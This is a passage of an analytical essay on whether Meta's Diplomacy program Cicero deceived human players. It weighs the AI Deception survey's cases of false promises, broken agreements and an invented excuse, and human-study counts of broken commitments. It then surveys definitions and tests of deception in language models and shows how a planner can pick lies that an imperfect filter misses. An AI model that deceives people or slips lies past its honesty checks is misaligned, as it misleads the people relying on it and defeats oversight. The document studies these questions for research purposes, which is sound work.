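Cicero's developers made two claims about its honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful", while admitting that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis went further on Twitter in November 2022. As Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reports, he described Cicero as "designed to never intentionally backstab", but added that "sometimes it changes its mind...". (To "stab" someone, in Diplomacy slang, is to attack an ally without warning.)

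"Largely" describes how often Cicero was honest, so a few lies would not refute it. The paper doesn't report what share of Cicero's messages in the league were honest. "Never intentionally" is a claim about how the program works, so a single planned lie would be strong evidence against it, even though Lewis was describing the design and not promising a result.

The best-known challenge to both claims came from *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive AI systems. Its first author, Peter Park, told Courthouse News that he found it suspicious that a program could rank in the top 10% at Diplomacy while being largely honest. He and his colleagues searched Cicero's game records and concluded that it planned deceptions, broke agreements and told outright lies.

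A false promise from Cicero could have arisen in three ways. Cicero might have already planned to break the promise when it sent the message. It might have planned to keep the promise and later changed its plan. Or the promise might have concerned something that Cicero's plans did not cover.

### The promise to England

In one league game Cicero played France. It asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and the two agreed on an invasion. Cicero then promised England its help against any invasion there. Once England accepted, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England thought it had French support.

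*AI Deception* calls this premeditated and argues that a change of mind cannot explain the promise, because Cicero made it after planning the betrayal with Germany.

That would be a strong argument about a person, who normally keeps a plan in mind from one conversation to the next. But Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message, about 18 times a turn, so each message could have matched the plan behind it. Cicero could have planned to attack when it wrote to Germany, to support England when it wrote to England, and to attack again at the end. The plan would have had to change twice at convenient moments. This would be quite a coincidence, but it is possible when two moves have nearly the same value, because each conversation makes the move under discussion look more likely. Cicero also handled its six conversations on separate machines, so its message to England may have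 been based on an outdated plan.

The promise may also have had no plan behind it. It was conditional, and an order in Diplomacy cannot contain an "if". If the invasion was due on a later turn, the promise concerned moves that the planner had not evaluated. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, an intent extends no further than the next turn on which units move. The invader would have been Germany, and an intent for a message to England does not include Germany's moves.

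*AI Deception* describes a strong form of planned deception, in which Cicero builds a fake alliance so that England will leave itself undefended. This is hard to reconcile with the published design, because it would take a component that plans a series of messages, and Cicero had none. A weaker form is quite possible. Suppose that Cicero planned to attack and one of its eight candidate messages falsely promised to defend England. The intent-correspondence filter could have missed it, as it missed about a third of mismatched messages in testing. The value-based filter would then have tended to keep it, because a reassured England was more likely to leave the sea open. The false promise would have survived partly because it was useful, even though no component had set out to deceive England.

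The published messages are not enough to determine which of these happened, because they are only a selection from the game and do not show Cicero's plan when it sent each one. The distinction matters less by the last message, because there Cicero described England's belief as mistaken, and the attack depended on England not finding out.

Cicero's filters tested each message against the current plan, but none of the published filters checked whether a promise to one player conflicted with an agreement already made with another. A shield that blocked incompatible promises, like the one sketched earlier for France and Belgium, might have stopped this promise whichever explanation is right.

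### Two broken agreements

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to set up a demilitarised zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with Russia. It attacked Russia anyway. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria.

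A change of plan explains the attack on Russia well. A non-aggression agreement is meant to last for many turns, but the planner optimised one turn at a time, and a modest gain on the board could outweigh its penalty for breaking a promise. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Cicero planned the attack when it made the agreement. But the planner had never evaluated whether to keep the agreement on later turns, so Cicero was sincere only in the sense that it was not planning to attack Russia that turn.

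The demilitarised zone is less clear, because the proposal to Germany followed so quickly. Cicero could have revised its plan in that time, or it could have agreed to the zone while already planning to attack, in a message that the filter missed. Either way, the constraint required a promise to match Cicero's plan only when Cicero made it, but England needed the promise to hold at least until both players had submitted their orders.

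Cicero's explanation to Russia is a separate problem, because the language model never received the planner's reasons. The explanation may have been accurate, since the planner did forecast attacks by other players and sometimes attacked first. But nothing connected the explanation to any such forecast. If the planner attacked because Austria stood to gain, Cicero gave Russia a false excuse, and no filter could have detected it.

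*AI Deception* holds that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must then be kept. By that standard, Lewis's defence fails even if all of Cicero's promises were sincere. A later critic agreed that Cicero had lied but thought the standard too strict, because people may reasonably withdraw from an agreement when circumstances change, especially if they say so in time.

Giving notice seems the right test of whether a player ended an agreement honestly. A player who told Russia the agreement was over before either side wrote its orders would have broken little or no trust, but would have lost the advantage of surprise. No rule required Cicero to give such notice, and nothing in its planner favored doing so.

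### The invented girlfriend

In the last incident in the survey, Cicero's servers failed for 10 minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, another player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the developers, had published the exchange in 2022.

Cicero's plans were orders for armies and fleets, so neither planned deception nor a revised plan explains this lie. The language model had learned from people, who give excuses like this one in online games. *AI Deception* suggests that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. It may have, but the value-based filter scored a message only by how it would change the recipient's next orders, and an excuse about a phone call would barely affect those orders.

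The excuse got past both the nonsense classifiers and the list of blocked phrases. It is the most clearly false statement among the cases, but also the weakest evidence that Cicero lied strategically.

### Meta's response

*AI Deception* first appeared in 2023 and came out in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024, when the news agency AFP asked Meta about it. According to AFP's story in Taipei Times (2024), Meta did not contest the claims about Cicero's deceptions. The company called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had trained the models only to play Diplomacy and had no plans to use the research in its products.

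This does not resolve the dispute about "never intentionally backstab". It is also a small admission, since the original paper had already acknowledged that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans. But the paper had not shown how such a contradiction looked to the player controlling England.

The survey describes four incidents, two of them from the same game, but Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. The survey also reports finding many other examples but gives no count. Searching for lies is a good way to test a claim that Cicero never lied, but it cannot show whether Cicero was "largely" honest. The survey says repeated deception helped Cicero win the game against England by a wide margin. That is plausible, but one game cannot show how Cicero would have done without deception.

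### Twenty-four games with human players

To measure how often Cicero and its opponents broke promises, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. Across all the games, people filled 69 places and Cicero filled 99. Each game lasted about three hours, for a total of just over 200 person-hours. The players exchanged 27,665 messages.

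Unlike the people in Meta's league, these people knew they were playing with a program. They did not know which players it controlled, and had to guess as the game went on. They also had ten minutes to negotiate each turn instead of five.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of Cicero held about 59% of the places and would have won about 14 games even if every player had been equally good. On average, Cicero ended with more territory than people playing the same country. The gaps were largest for Austria (7.9 supply centres to 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 to 1.1), while people playing Italy did about as well as Cicero.

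To find promises, the researchers had to turn ordinary English into a form that a program could compare with a list of orders. They used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. Annotators first applied it to 8,878 passages from earlier human games. About half of these said nothing about moves, and most of the rest left something out, such as which unit would move or from where, because the players could see the board.

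The team then trained a model to translate English into the notation. Labeling each message with its sender and recipient improved the model's accuracy, as did replacing "I" and "you" with country names. Its score on a standard measure of agreement with human annotators rose from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

The test for a broken commitment is simple once the model has extracted the promised order. If *a* is an order that player *i* promised and *A* is the set of orders that *i* submitted at the end of the turn, then

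broken commitment = 1 if *a* is not in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a promise. If England offers to support a German move into Sweden, Germany agrees, and the German fleet goes to Norway instead, Germany has broken a promise. Under this test, a lie, a change of mind and a mistake in entering the orders all count equally as broken promises.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
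|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

Cicero broke its word to people about half as often per message as people broke theirs to each other. If Cicero had broken its word at the same rate in Meta's league, its 5,277 messages there would have included about 40 broken commitments, or one per game. The incidents in *AI Deception* are therefore about what one would expect to find by searching a mostly honest program's records.

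Counting broken commitments per message, however, makes Cicero look more honest because it wrote so much. Each copy sent about 205 messages per game, and each person about 107. On average, each copy of Cicero broke 1.3 commitments per game, almost the same as the 1.4 for each person. The fairest figure would be the share of promises that each side broke, since a player who sends many messages but makes few promises will look honest when broken promises are counted per message. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report that share.

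### What the count leaves out

The detector also made many mistakes. Expert players checked about 4,800 of the messages and judged 28 to be lies. The detector flagged 39 messages, but only 20 were among the 28, so its precision was 0.51 and its recall was 0.71.

Many false alarms came from misread English. In one game, Italy said it would make a certain retreat if another player forced its unit out of Serbia. The detector missed the condition and treated the reply as a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes output a move when a player had only written "sure". People and Cicero write differently, so these errors may not have affected both equally. With only 53 cases in one group and 35 in another, even a moderate imbalance could change the comparison.

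The cases that the detector could not detect are more important. It searched for specific moves and compared each reply only with the message before it, so it missed false offers of alliance and deals that players worked out over a long conversation. In one such conversation, a person playing Germany agreed to keep the border with France demilitarised, which included leaving Ruhr empty, but moved into Ruhr on the same turn.

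Cicero's correspondence filter covered statements about its orders for the current turn, the same statements that Wongkamjan and colleagues could count. Statements about a demilitarised zone, a non-aggression agreement or a girlfriend mostly fall outside both the filter and the count. The measured rate therefore describes Cicero's honesty where its design made honesty most likely, while the cases in *AI Deception* come largely from statements the filter did not cover.

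A rate also counts every broken promise equally. DeepMind's tuned contract-breaker seldom broke a contract, but it did so when betrayal benefited it most. How much Cicero's 53 broken commitments harmed people would depend on when Cicero broke them and what the other player had risked by relying on them.

### Lies and changes of mind

People in the study marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral. They marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies, which included more than false promises. That is more than three times their rate of broken commitments. Cicero could not label its own messages, so no comparable figure exists for it. The finding that people were more deceptive than Cicero is therefore based on the narrower count of broken commitments.

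Wongkamjan and colleagues report that, of all the messages people sent, 3.7% were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. People lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other, so they still lied to Cicero at more than twice the rate. The researchers think this is because people believed Cicero would not hold a grudge.

The labels are also relevant to Lewis's remark about Cicero changing its mind. In a sample of 1,611 human players' messages, experts who could see what happened afterwards judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had not marked 13 of them as lies. One person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Another, playing England, truthfully said that an army was holding London and later ordered it to Edinburgh.

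Some of these people may have mislabelled their messages, but the researchers believe that others were honest when they wrote them and later decided to break their word. If so, much of what looks like lying in human Diplomacy is also a change of mind, as it was with Cicero. Cicero could change its plans more often than people do, though, and its only record of a commitment to an earlier plan was the conversation itself.

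The same kind of comparison could settle part of the argument about Cicero, because the program has a plan when it writes each message. It would separate promises that contradicted Cicero's plan when it sent them from promises that matched the plan but were broken because the plan later changed. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared promises only with the final orders, so their 53 cases mix the two. Meta has released Cicero's code, so anyone who ran new games with it could record the plan behind every message.

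Other players' impressions are weak evidence of how honest Cicero was. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But of their 162 suspicions about messages between people, only five were correct, and they missed 40 other lies. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players. Everyone knew that a program was in the game, so the extra suspicion may reflect what people expect of programs, or Cicero's tendency to write messages that did not quite make sense.

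Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that Cicero's conversation over a game was "garbage", made up of things Diplomacy players had said before and unrelated to what it was doing. That is harsher than the evidence supports, since even unfiltered messages contradicted the plan only about 7% of the time in the developers' own test. But a message can avoid contradicting a plan by having little to do with it, and Cicero could have broken few promises because many of its messages promised nothing.

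### Persuasion

A lie does harm only if the listener acts on it, so the researchers also measured persuasion. Before each round of negotiation, they recorded the orders each player planned to give. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient submitted an order that the sender had suggested and the recipient had not originally planned.

People and Cicero both made such suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people 21.1% of the time and persuaded Cicero 8.6% of the time. Cicero persuaded people 10.9% of the time and persuaded other copies of itself 7.0% of the time. The detector was more reliable here, with a precision of 0.81, because it had a record of what each player had intended.

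So Cicero was about half as persuasive with people as they were with each other. These figures are hard to reconcile with Park's description of Cicero, in Courthouse News, as "a master of deception". Cicero sometimes deceived people, and did so very effectively in the game against England. But in the only games where anyone measured these things, it broke its word no more often than people did and had less influence over what other players did.

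### How much Cicero's messages mattered

The developers presented Cicero's strong play as notable partly because it was honest in a game where many players lie. This implies that one might have expected honesty to put it at a disadvantage. But honesty in conversation can be a disadvantage only if conversation affects the result.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games with a copy of Cicero in every seat. In each game, three randomly chosen countries could message each other and the other four could not communicate. In 60 games, the three wrote in ordinary English. In another 60, only the content about game actions got through. In the remaining 60, the program replaced each message with a random one from an old human game, sent in the same year by a player of the same country.

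The kind of message made almost no difference. Messages limited to game actions did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Full English did no better. The choice of country mattered much more, with France worth 2.8 supply centres more than Russia, the median country.

No people took part in this experiment, although USC Viterbi's article could suggest otherwise because it describes the experiment straight after the games against people. The researchers planned to limit Cicero's messages in games against people in a later experiment.

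That matters because copies of Cicero respond unusually little to messages. They persuaded each other only 7% of the time, and their planner discounts any proposal that looks bad for the player receiving it. People are easier to influence, and they expect replies to their messages. In Meta's league, the other players would soon have taken someone who sent random old messages for a machine or a fool, and they might have attacked that player first.

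Diplodocus, the earlier program from the same laboratory, scored about as well against people in the version of the game without messages as Cicero did in the league. This is some further evidence that good moves were enough. But the opponents and rules were different, and nobody else could talk in the silent version either, so the result shows only that a program can get scores of this size from tactics alone.

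If Cicero's messages contributed little to its results, its developers could restrict lying with almost no loss in performance, because lying would have gained Cicero little. The same restriction would hurt a better negotiator more. In Wongkamjan's study, about one in five suggestions between human players changed the recipient's orders, and a program that persuaded as often would have more opportunities to gain from false promises.

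To measure how much Cicero loses by being honest, researchers would have to have two versions play against people, one that always wrote messages based on its true plan and one that could use a false plan whenever its planner predicted a gain from doing so. Even then, the result would apply only to programs with Cicero's modest ability to persuade.

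## Defining deception so that a program can test for it

Part of the disagreement over Cicero is about definitions. *AI Deception* counted a broken agreement as dishonest even if Cicero had meant to keep it, while Cicero's developers asked only whether each message matched the plan behind it. A filter needs a settled definition because it has to accept or reject each candidate message before the listener responds, using only what the program has on record.

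Six cases show where the main definitions differ. Five involve the hypothetical program that sells second-hand bicycles, and the other comes from Diplomacy.

- **Flat lie:** the records show worn brakes, and the program tells the buyer that they are fine.
- **Misleading truth:** the buyer asks about the brakes, and the program replies that the bicycle has had one careful owner.
- **Strategic silence:** the buyer remarks that the brakes must be fine, and the program does not correct this.
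- **Permitted bluff:** Russia promises to leave Prussia and orders its army to stay, as the rules of Diplomacy allow.
- **Dropped promise:** the program promises to hold the bicycle until Saturday and means to, but on Friday somebody offers more and it sells.
- **Mistake:** the records wrongly list the worn brakes as sound, and the program passes this on.

### Lying and intentional deception

A lie, by the traditional definition, is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out that the statement need not actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner lied even though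 his statement was true. A filter against lying therefore has to compare a message with the program's records rather than with the facts.

Lying also requires a statement. A filter built on this rule blocks the claim that the brakes are fine but allows the remark about the careful owner and the silence.

Deception is broader than lying. Its traditional definition is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This includes misleading someone with true statements or without words, as when a householder deceives a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. But unlike lying, deception requires that someone be fooled. A filter has to act before anyone knows the result, so it must either predict what the listener will believe or block attempts to deceive as well.

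The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception much more broadly in *The intent to deceive* (1977). They counted four results as deception: a person acquires a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief, or fails to gain one. The deceiver may cause each result or merely allow it, which makes eight forms. None of them requires intent. On this view, the program deceives the buyer both by keeping quiet and by passing on a faulty record.

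Other philosophers object that ignorance is different from error. Hiding the newspaper page about a distant earthquake from someone leaves them uninformed but doesn't give them a false belief. The distinction matters in Diplomacy because a filter built on Chisholm and Feehan's widest version would forbid France from keeping any plan secret. Even a version limited to false beliefs would require France to correct Germany if Germany mistakenly wrote that Munich was safe to leave empty.

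### Deception as a pattern that pays

*AI Deception* defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition avoids the question of what a program believes or intends. The paper's examples include programs that deceived without words, such as AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that sent forces to one place as a distraction in the video game StarCraft II, and Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding.

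An investigator can apply this functional rule using only records of behaviour. The rule also covers broken promises. If the bicycle program regularly promises to hold bicycles and then sells them to higher bidders, its promises create profitable false beliefs, even if each promise was sincere. Mistakes can also count as deception. A program that learned from sales results might come to overrate its own stock, and its errors would then consistently mislead buyers in ways that help sales.

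The word "systematically" makes this definition a poor fit for a filter. A pattern shows up over many messages, but a filter judges one candidate message at a time, so it would have no ground for rejecting a first lie. The definition is better suited to auditing the messages from many games.

A developer can get closer to a rule for individual conversations by measuring how far each one moves the listener's beliefs from the truth, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their house seller. Their measure covers both intentional and unintentional deception. It also matched people's judgements of deception more closely than four earlier measures, which is some evidence that the effect on the listener is a large part of what people mean by "deception".

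### A causal definition

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors, keeps belief and intention but defines both by behaviour. Sahbane and colleagues, a team that included Ward, restate the definition for a speaker *S*, a target *T* and a proposition *φ*. *S* deceives *T* about *φ* if

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision;
2. *T* believes *φ*, and *φ* is false;
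3. *S* does not believe *φ*.

In this sense, an agent believes *φ* if it acts as though it had observed that *φ* is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that *φ* is false.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in detail. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

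In symbols, let *π* be the agent's strategy, *π*′ an alternative, *U* the agent's payoff and *E* an average over everything uncertain. The agent intends an outcome *O* if, for some *π*′,

*E*[*U* under *π*] ≤ *E*[*U* under *π*′, with *O* fixed as it would be under *π*],

and fixing anything less than *O* would not be enough. This last requirement excludes side effects such as the loss of the car. A fuller version covers people who act for several reasons at once.

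The bluffing game from Sahbane and colleagues' experiments shows the definition at work. A weak player that defends instead of retreating avoids an attack, worth 2 points, but gives up the 1 point for acting according to its type. The player is strong nine times out of ten, which gives these averages:

| Player's strategy | Points when strong | Points when weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
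| Act according to type | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Act according to type, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

In a game where the player is weak and defends, let *φ* be "the player is strong". Always defending earns 2.9 points, less than the 3.0 that honesty would earn if the opponent were certain not to attack. The player therefore intends to prevent the attack. The opponent does not attack, just as it would not if it saw that the player was strong, but it would have attacked if it saw that the player was weak. It therefore believes *φ*, which is false. The player defends whether it is strong or weak, so its actions do not depend on *φ* and it does not believe *φ*. All three conditions hold, so the bluff is deception.

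This is a thin notion of belief. The player can see that it is weak, yet by the same test it does not believe that it is weak either. Condition 3 works because it requires only that the speaker not believe *φ*, not that it believe the opposite.

The definition also explains the experimental results. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can influence the outcome and the outcome can influence its payoff. Cutting the link between the player's action and the opponent's decision removed the first influence. It also ended honest communication in the guessing game, because an honest attempt to inform someone satisfies condition 1 too. Sahbane and colleagues' shield did better because it checked all three conditions.

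A planner could run the intention test itself, because it already simulates the listener. In the bicycle example, the lie earned the seller $100 and disclosure earned $60. If the planner repeated the simulation but kept the buyer's decision as it was after the lie, disclosure would also earn $100. The lie's advantage therefore came entirely from its effect on the buyer.

The causal rule misses some lies. A buyer who plans to replace the brakes anyway has no belief about them in this sense, because nothing the buyer does depends on their condition. The rule would therefore let the program tell that buyer any falsehood about the brakes. It would probably also miss Cicero's lie about having a girlfriend, since the excuse hardly affected anybody's orders.

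The rule can also be too strict, because the three conditions do not require the speaker to have caused the false belief. For example, the buyer might assume on their own that the brakes work, and the program might then win the sale by truthfully offering a lower price. The program intended the sale, the buyer's belief is false, and the program does not share it, so the rule counts the truthful offer as deception. In Diplomacy, a filter using this rule could stop France from making Germany a genuine offer about Belgium while Germany had a false belief about Munich.

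### The six cases compared

The table applies the traditional definitions of lying and deception, as well as the functional and causal rules. Every column except the one on lying assumes that the listener forms the false belief and acts on it.

| Case | Lying | Intentional deception | Functional rule | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat lie | yes | yes | if habitual | yes |
| Misleading truth | no | yes | if habitual | yes |
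| Strategic silence | no | disputed | if habitual | yes |
| Permitted bluff | yes | yes | if habitual | yes |
| Dropped promise | no | no | if habitual | not when made |
| Mistake | no | no | only if such errors pay | no |

No column exempts permitted bluffs, which is awkward for a program built to play poker or Diplomacy. Some philosophers would exempt them. Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly agreed to hear falsehoods. Thomas Carson argues that a lie requires the speaker to vouch for the statement, and that two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits are not vouching for what they say. Chisholm and Feehan likewise thought that a speaker lies only when he believes the listener has good reason to trust the statement.

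Carson objected that, on Chisholm and Feehan's definition, a notoriously dishonest person could never lie to people who he knew distrusted him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Carson's own definition has the same result. This would be a serious defect in a filter, because the program would be freer to lie as its reputation got worse. A developer who wants to permit bluffing would do better to list the permitted bluffs in advance. It is doubtful that such an exemption should cover promises in Diplomacy, since players still rely on them.

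A rule that checks only a single moment cannot catch a promise that the program makes and later drops. Ward and colleagues restrict their formal model to one decision, but breaking a promise takes two. The program's later silence might count as deception, but only if the program gains from the other side's reliance on the promise. A bicycle seller gains nothing from a buyer's wasted journey on Saturday, whereas France may gain a good deal if England keeps its fleet where it sent it because of a promise France has since abandoned. To prevent both kinds of broken promise, a developer needs a separate rule that commitments stand until the program openly cancels them.

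The definitions differ on whether a mistake counts as deception, but this makes little difference to how a filter works. When the program's records are wrong, it cannot detect the error, so any test that uses those records will pass the false statement. The difference matters mainly to someone who later checks the program's messages against the facts.

### Definitions for language models

Mistakes matter far more in research on language models, which produce many false statements for no evident purpose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception as any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. In their example, a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack the facts, it may agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may be pursuing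 an aim such as keeping the user engaged. Their definition covers all three cases, but they call the deception "strategic" only in the last, and only if there is evidence that the model selected the falsehood to advance an objective.

They also divide deception into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which correspond closely to the flat lie, the strategic silence and the misleading truth. All 50 benchmarks in their survey test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on distortion. Omission is hard to test because somebody has to specify what the model should have said. A developer who tuned a filter on these benchmarks would mostly be training it to catch flat lies, and the planner would then select messages that deceive in the other two ways.

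*The Secret Agenda* (2025) also leaves the model's beliefs out of its working definition, which covers output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading and lacks transparency. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) concedes that a definition without intent is broader than the ordinary one. It reserves "strategic deception" for systems that can produce true output but produce deceptive output when a reward or an instruction favours deception.

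*ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, offers a more practical rule for a filter. Under this rule, a claim is deceptive if it conflicts with the evidence available to the system, or presents something as settled or verified when that evidence does not support it. The misrepresentation must also be material, meaning that correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands or decides. If the bicycle program has no record of an inspection, its claim that the brakes are fine is deceptive even if they work. Some philosophers similarly hold that people lie when they assert something without qualification and have no idea whether it is true.

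Other researchers keep intention in the definition. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The paper requires both deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour, and measures them separately. Its tests ask a model whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. Errors that fall mostly in one direction count as evidence of intention, and the researchers also compare the model's answer with its later answer to a simpler question. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gives its graders a list of things to excuse, including miscalculations, deceptive plans that the model considered but abandoned, and accidental mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer.

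*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses games whose rules define which moves count as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's intention. In one game, a model advises a partner on a route through a maze, and any recommended move off a shortest path counts as deceptive. Labelling this way is quick and consistent, but a model that misread the maze would get the same label as one that misled its partner on purpose.

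### Whether a system without stable beliefs can lie

Most of these definitions either assume that a system has beliefs and intentions or avoid that assumption. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to establish a model's beliefs by experiment. It puts the model under pressure to lie about a proposition, then asks about it three times without pressure. If the pressured answer contradicts the unpressured ones, the benchmark counts the pressured answer as a lie. If the unpressured answers are inconsistent, the benchmark records "no belief" and does not count a lie.

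Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such answers carry over from one context to another. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its answers honest. In a scenario from MASK, by contrast, Gemini played a guard who tells the US president that a secret facility is secure. Its reply included stage directions about the guard's posture and steady voice, as if Gemini were writing fiction, in which case it was not lying to anyone.

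They argue more broadly that people infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good guess about what it wants. A dog that whines at the door may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without intending to mislead its owner. An experimenter can test this by changing what the owner seems to believe and watching whether the dog changes tactics. With a language model, researchers are unsure of its goals as well as its beliefs, and in a pure conversation it takes no actions that they can compare with its words.

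Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows that a single output can prove little. A machine could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time, even though nothing in it favours concealment.

In Shkolnikov's other example, which also applies to promises, a user asks a model to choose a secret number and reply only "done", then later asks what the number was. If the model runs without randomness until the final answer, its internal state up to that point is identical in every repetition. If it then answers 7 in one run and 3 in another, it cannot have chosen either number beforehand. A language model's statement that it intends to do something may likewise not describe any existing plan, in which case the promise would be neither sincere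 nor insincere in the ordinary sense.

The opposing case starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. On this view, a program can believe something without having a brain or consciousness. *AI Deception* argues that if beliefs and goals are the best way to predict what a system will do, that is meaningful evidence that the system has them. The survey also responds to the point about fiction, arguing that even if language models only play roles, they can play deceptive ones, and the people they mislead come to the same harm.

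Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test of intention on OpenAI's GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana without prompting, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. By their test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. On a naive reading, the result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. Tests of this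 kind are hard to interpret because changing one fact in a prompt can change several things in the model at once.

Shkolnikov proposes a cleaner comparison. A model that has traded on inside information may falsely deny it, and one that has not may falsely confess. Only the denial protects a profit, so a model that prefers only that falsehood is responding to its benefit. In experiments with two families of open models, some deceptive-looking behaviour had no such mechanism behind it. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer. This is good evidence that some language models are sensitive to the value of misleading someone, but it does not show that they formed that aim themselves, since a prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

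The dispute matters less for building a filter than for deciding whether to blame a machine. A filter needs something that stays fixed long enough to compare with a message, whether or not anyone calls it a belief. In Cicero, the planned orders served this purpose for statements about its next move. Its correspondence filter was also broader than a rule against lying, because it tested how a message changed the apparent likelihood of the plan. A true remark about one army could fail if it made another army's planned attack look less likely.

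Testing statements about anything else requires a different record. MASK's approach would let a model assert things on which it has no settled view, because the assertions would contradict no belief. A rule like *ASSERT*'s requires a claim to have support before the system presents it as true. Nothing in Cicero's records indicated that it had a girlfriend, so under that rule an auditor could have flagged the excuse without deciding what Cicero believed, provided the falsehood was material to the other player.

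## Detecting deception, and what search does to an imperfect detector

A developer who has defined deception still needs a detector that can apply the definition. Current detectors miss many lies and flag many honest statements. If a system writes one message and sends it unless the detector flags it, lies get through at the detector's ordinary miss rate. A planner compares many candidate messages, and when lying is advantageous, it will tend to pick a lie that the detector has missed.

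### Lies between Diplomacy players

Human performance is a low standard for a lie detector to meet. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with Cicero, people flagged 162 of one another's messages as lies, and only five were (a precision of 3%). Those five were among 45 lies in total (a recall of 11%). Flagging 162 messages at random would have given a precision of 2% and a recall of 7%.

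In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published a dataset for automatic lie detection, drawn from 12 games in which players marked whether each message they sent was a lie. Of its 17,289 messages, 842 (about 5%) are lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues sorted these lies in *Should I Trust You?* (2025) and found that only 286 were about moves. The rest included feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information.

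They then built a detector for offers that are too good to be true. For each proposal in which one player asks another to make certain moves, it uses Cicero's value function to estimate what each player would gain or lose if the sender broke its word. Suppose France offers to support an English move into Belgium. The values below are invented.

| England | France | Value to England | Value to France |
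|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | keeps its promise | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| keeps to its own plan | keeps its promise | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| accepts | betrays England | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| keeps to its own plan | betrays England | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The detector computes three differences. The "bait" is what England gains by accepting if France is sincere, here 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03. The "switch" is what England loses if it accepts and France betrays it, 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. The "edge" is how much more France gets from the betrayal because England accepted, 0.24 − 0.19 = 0.05. A sincere ally could make the same offer, so these differences measure only how tempting a lie would be. A small neural network combines the three differences with a representation of the message's wording.

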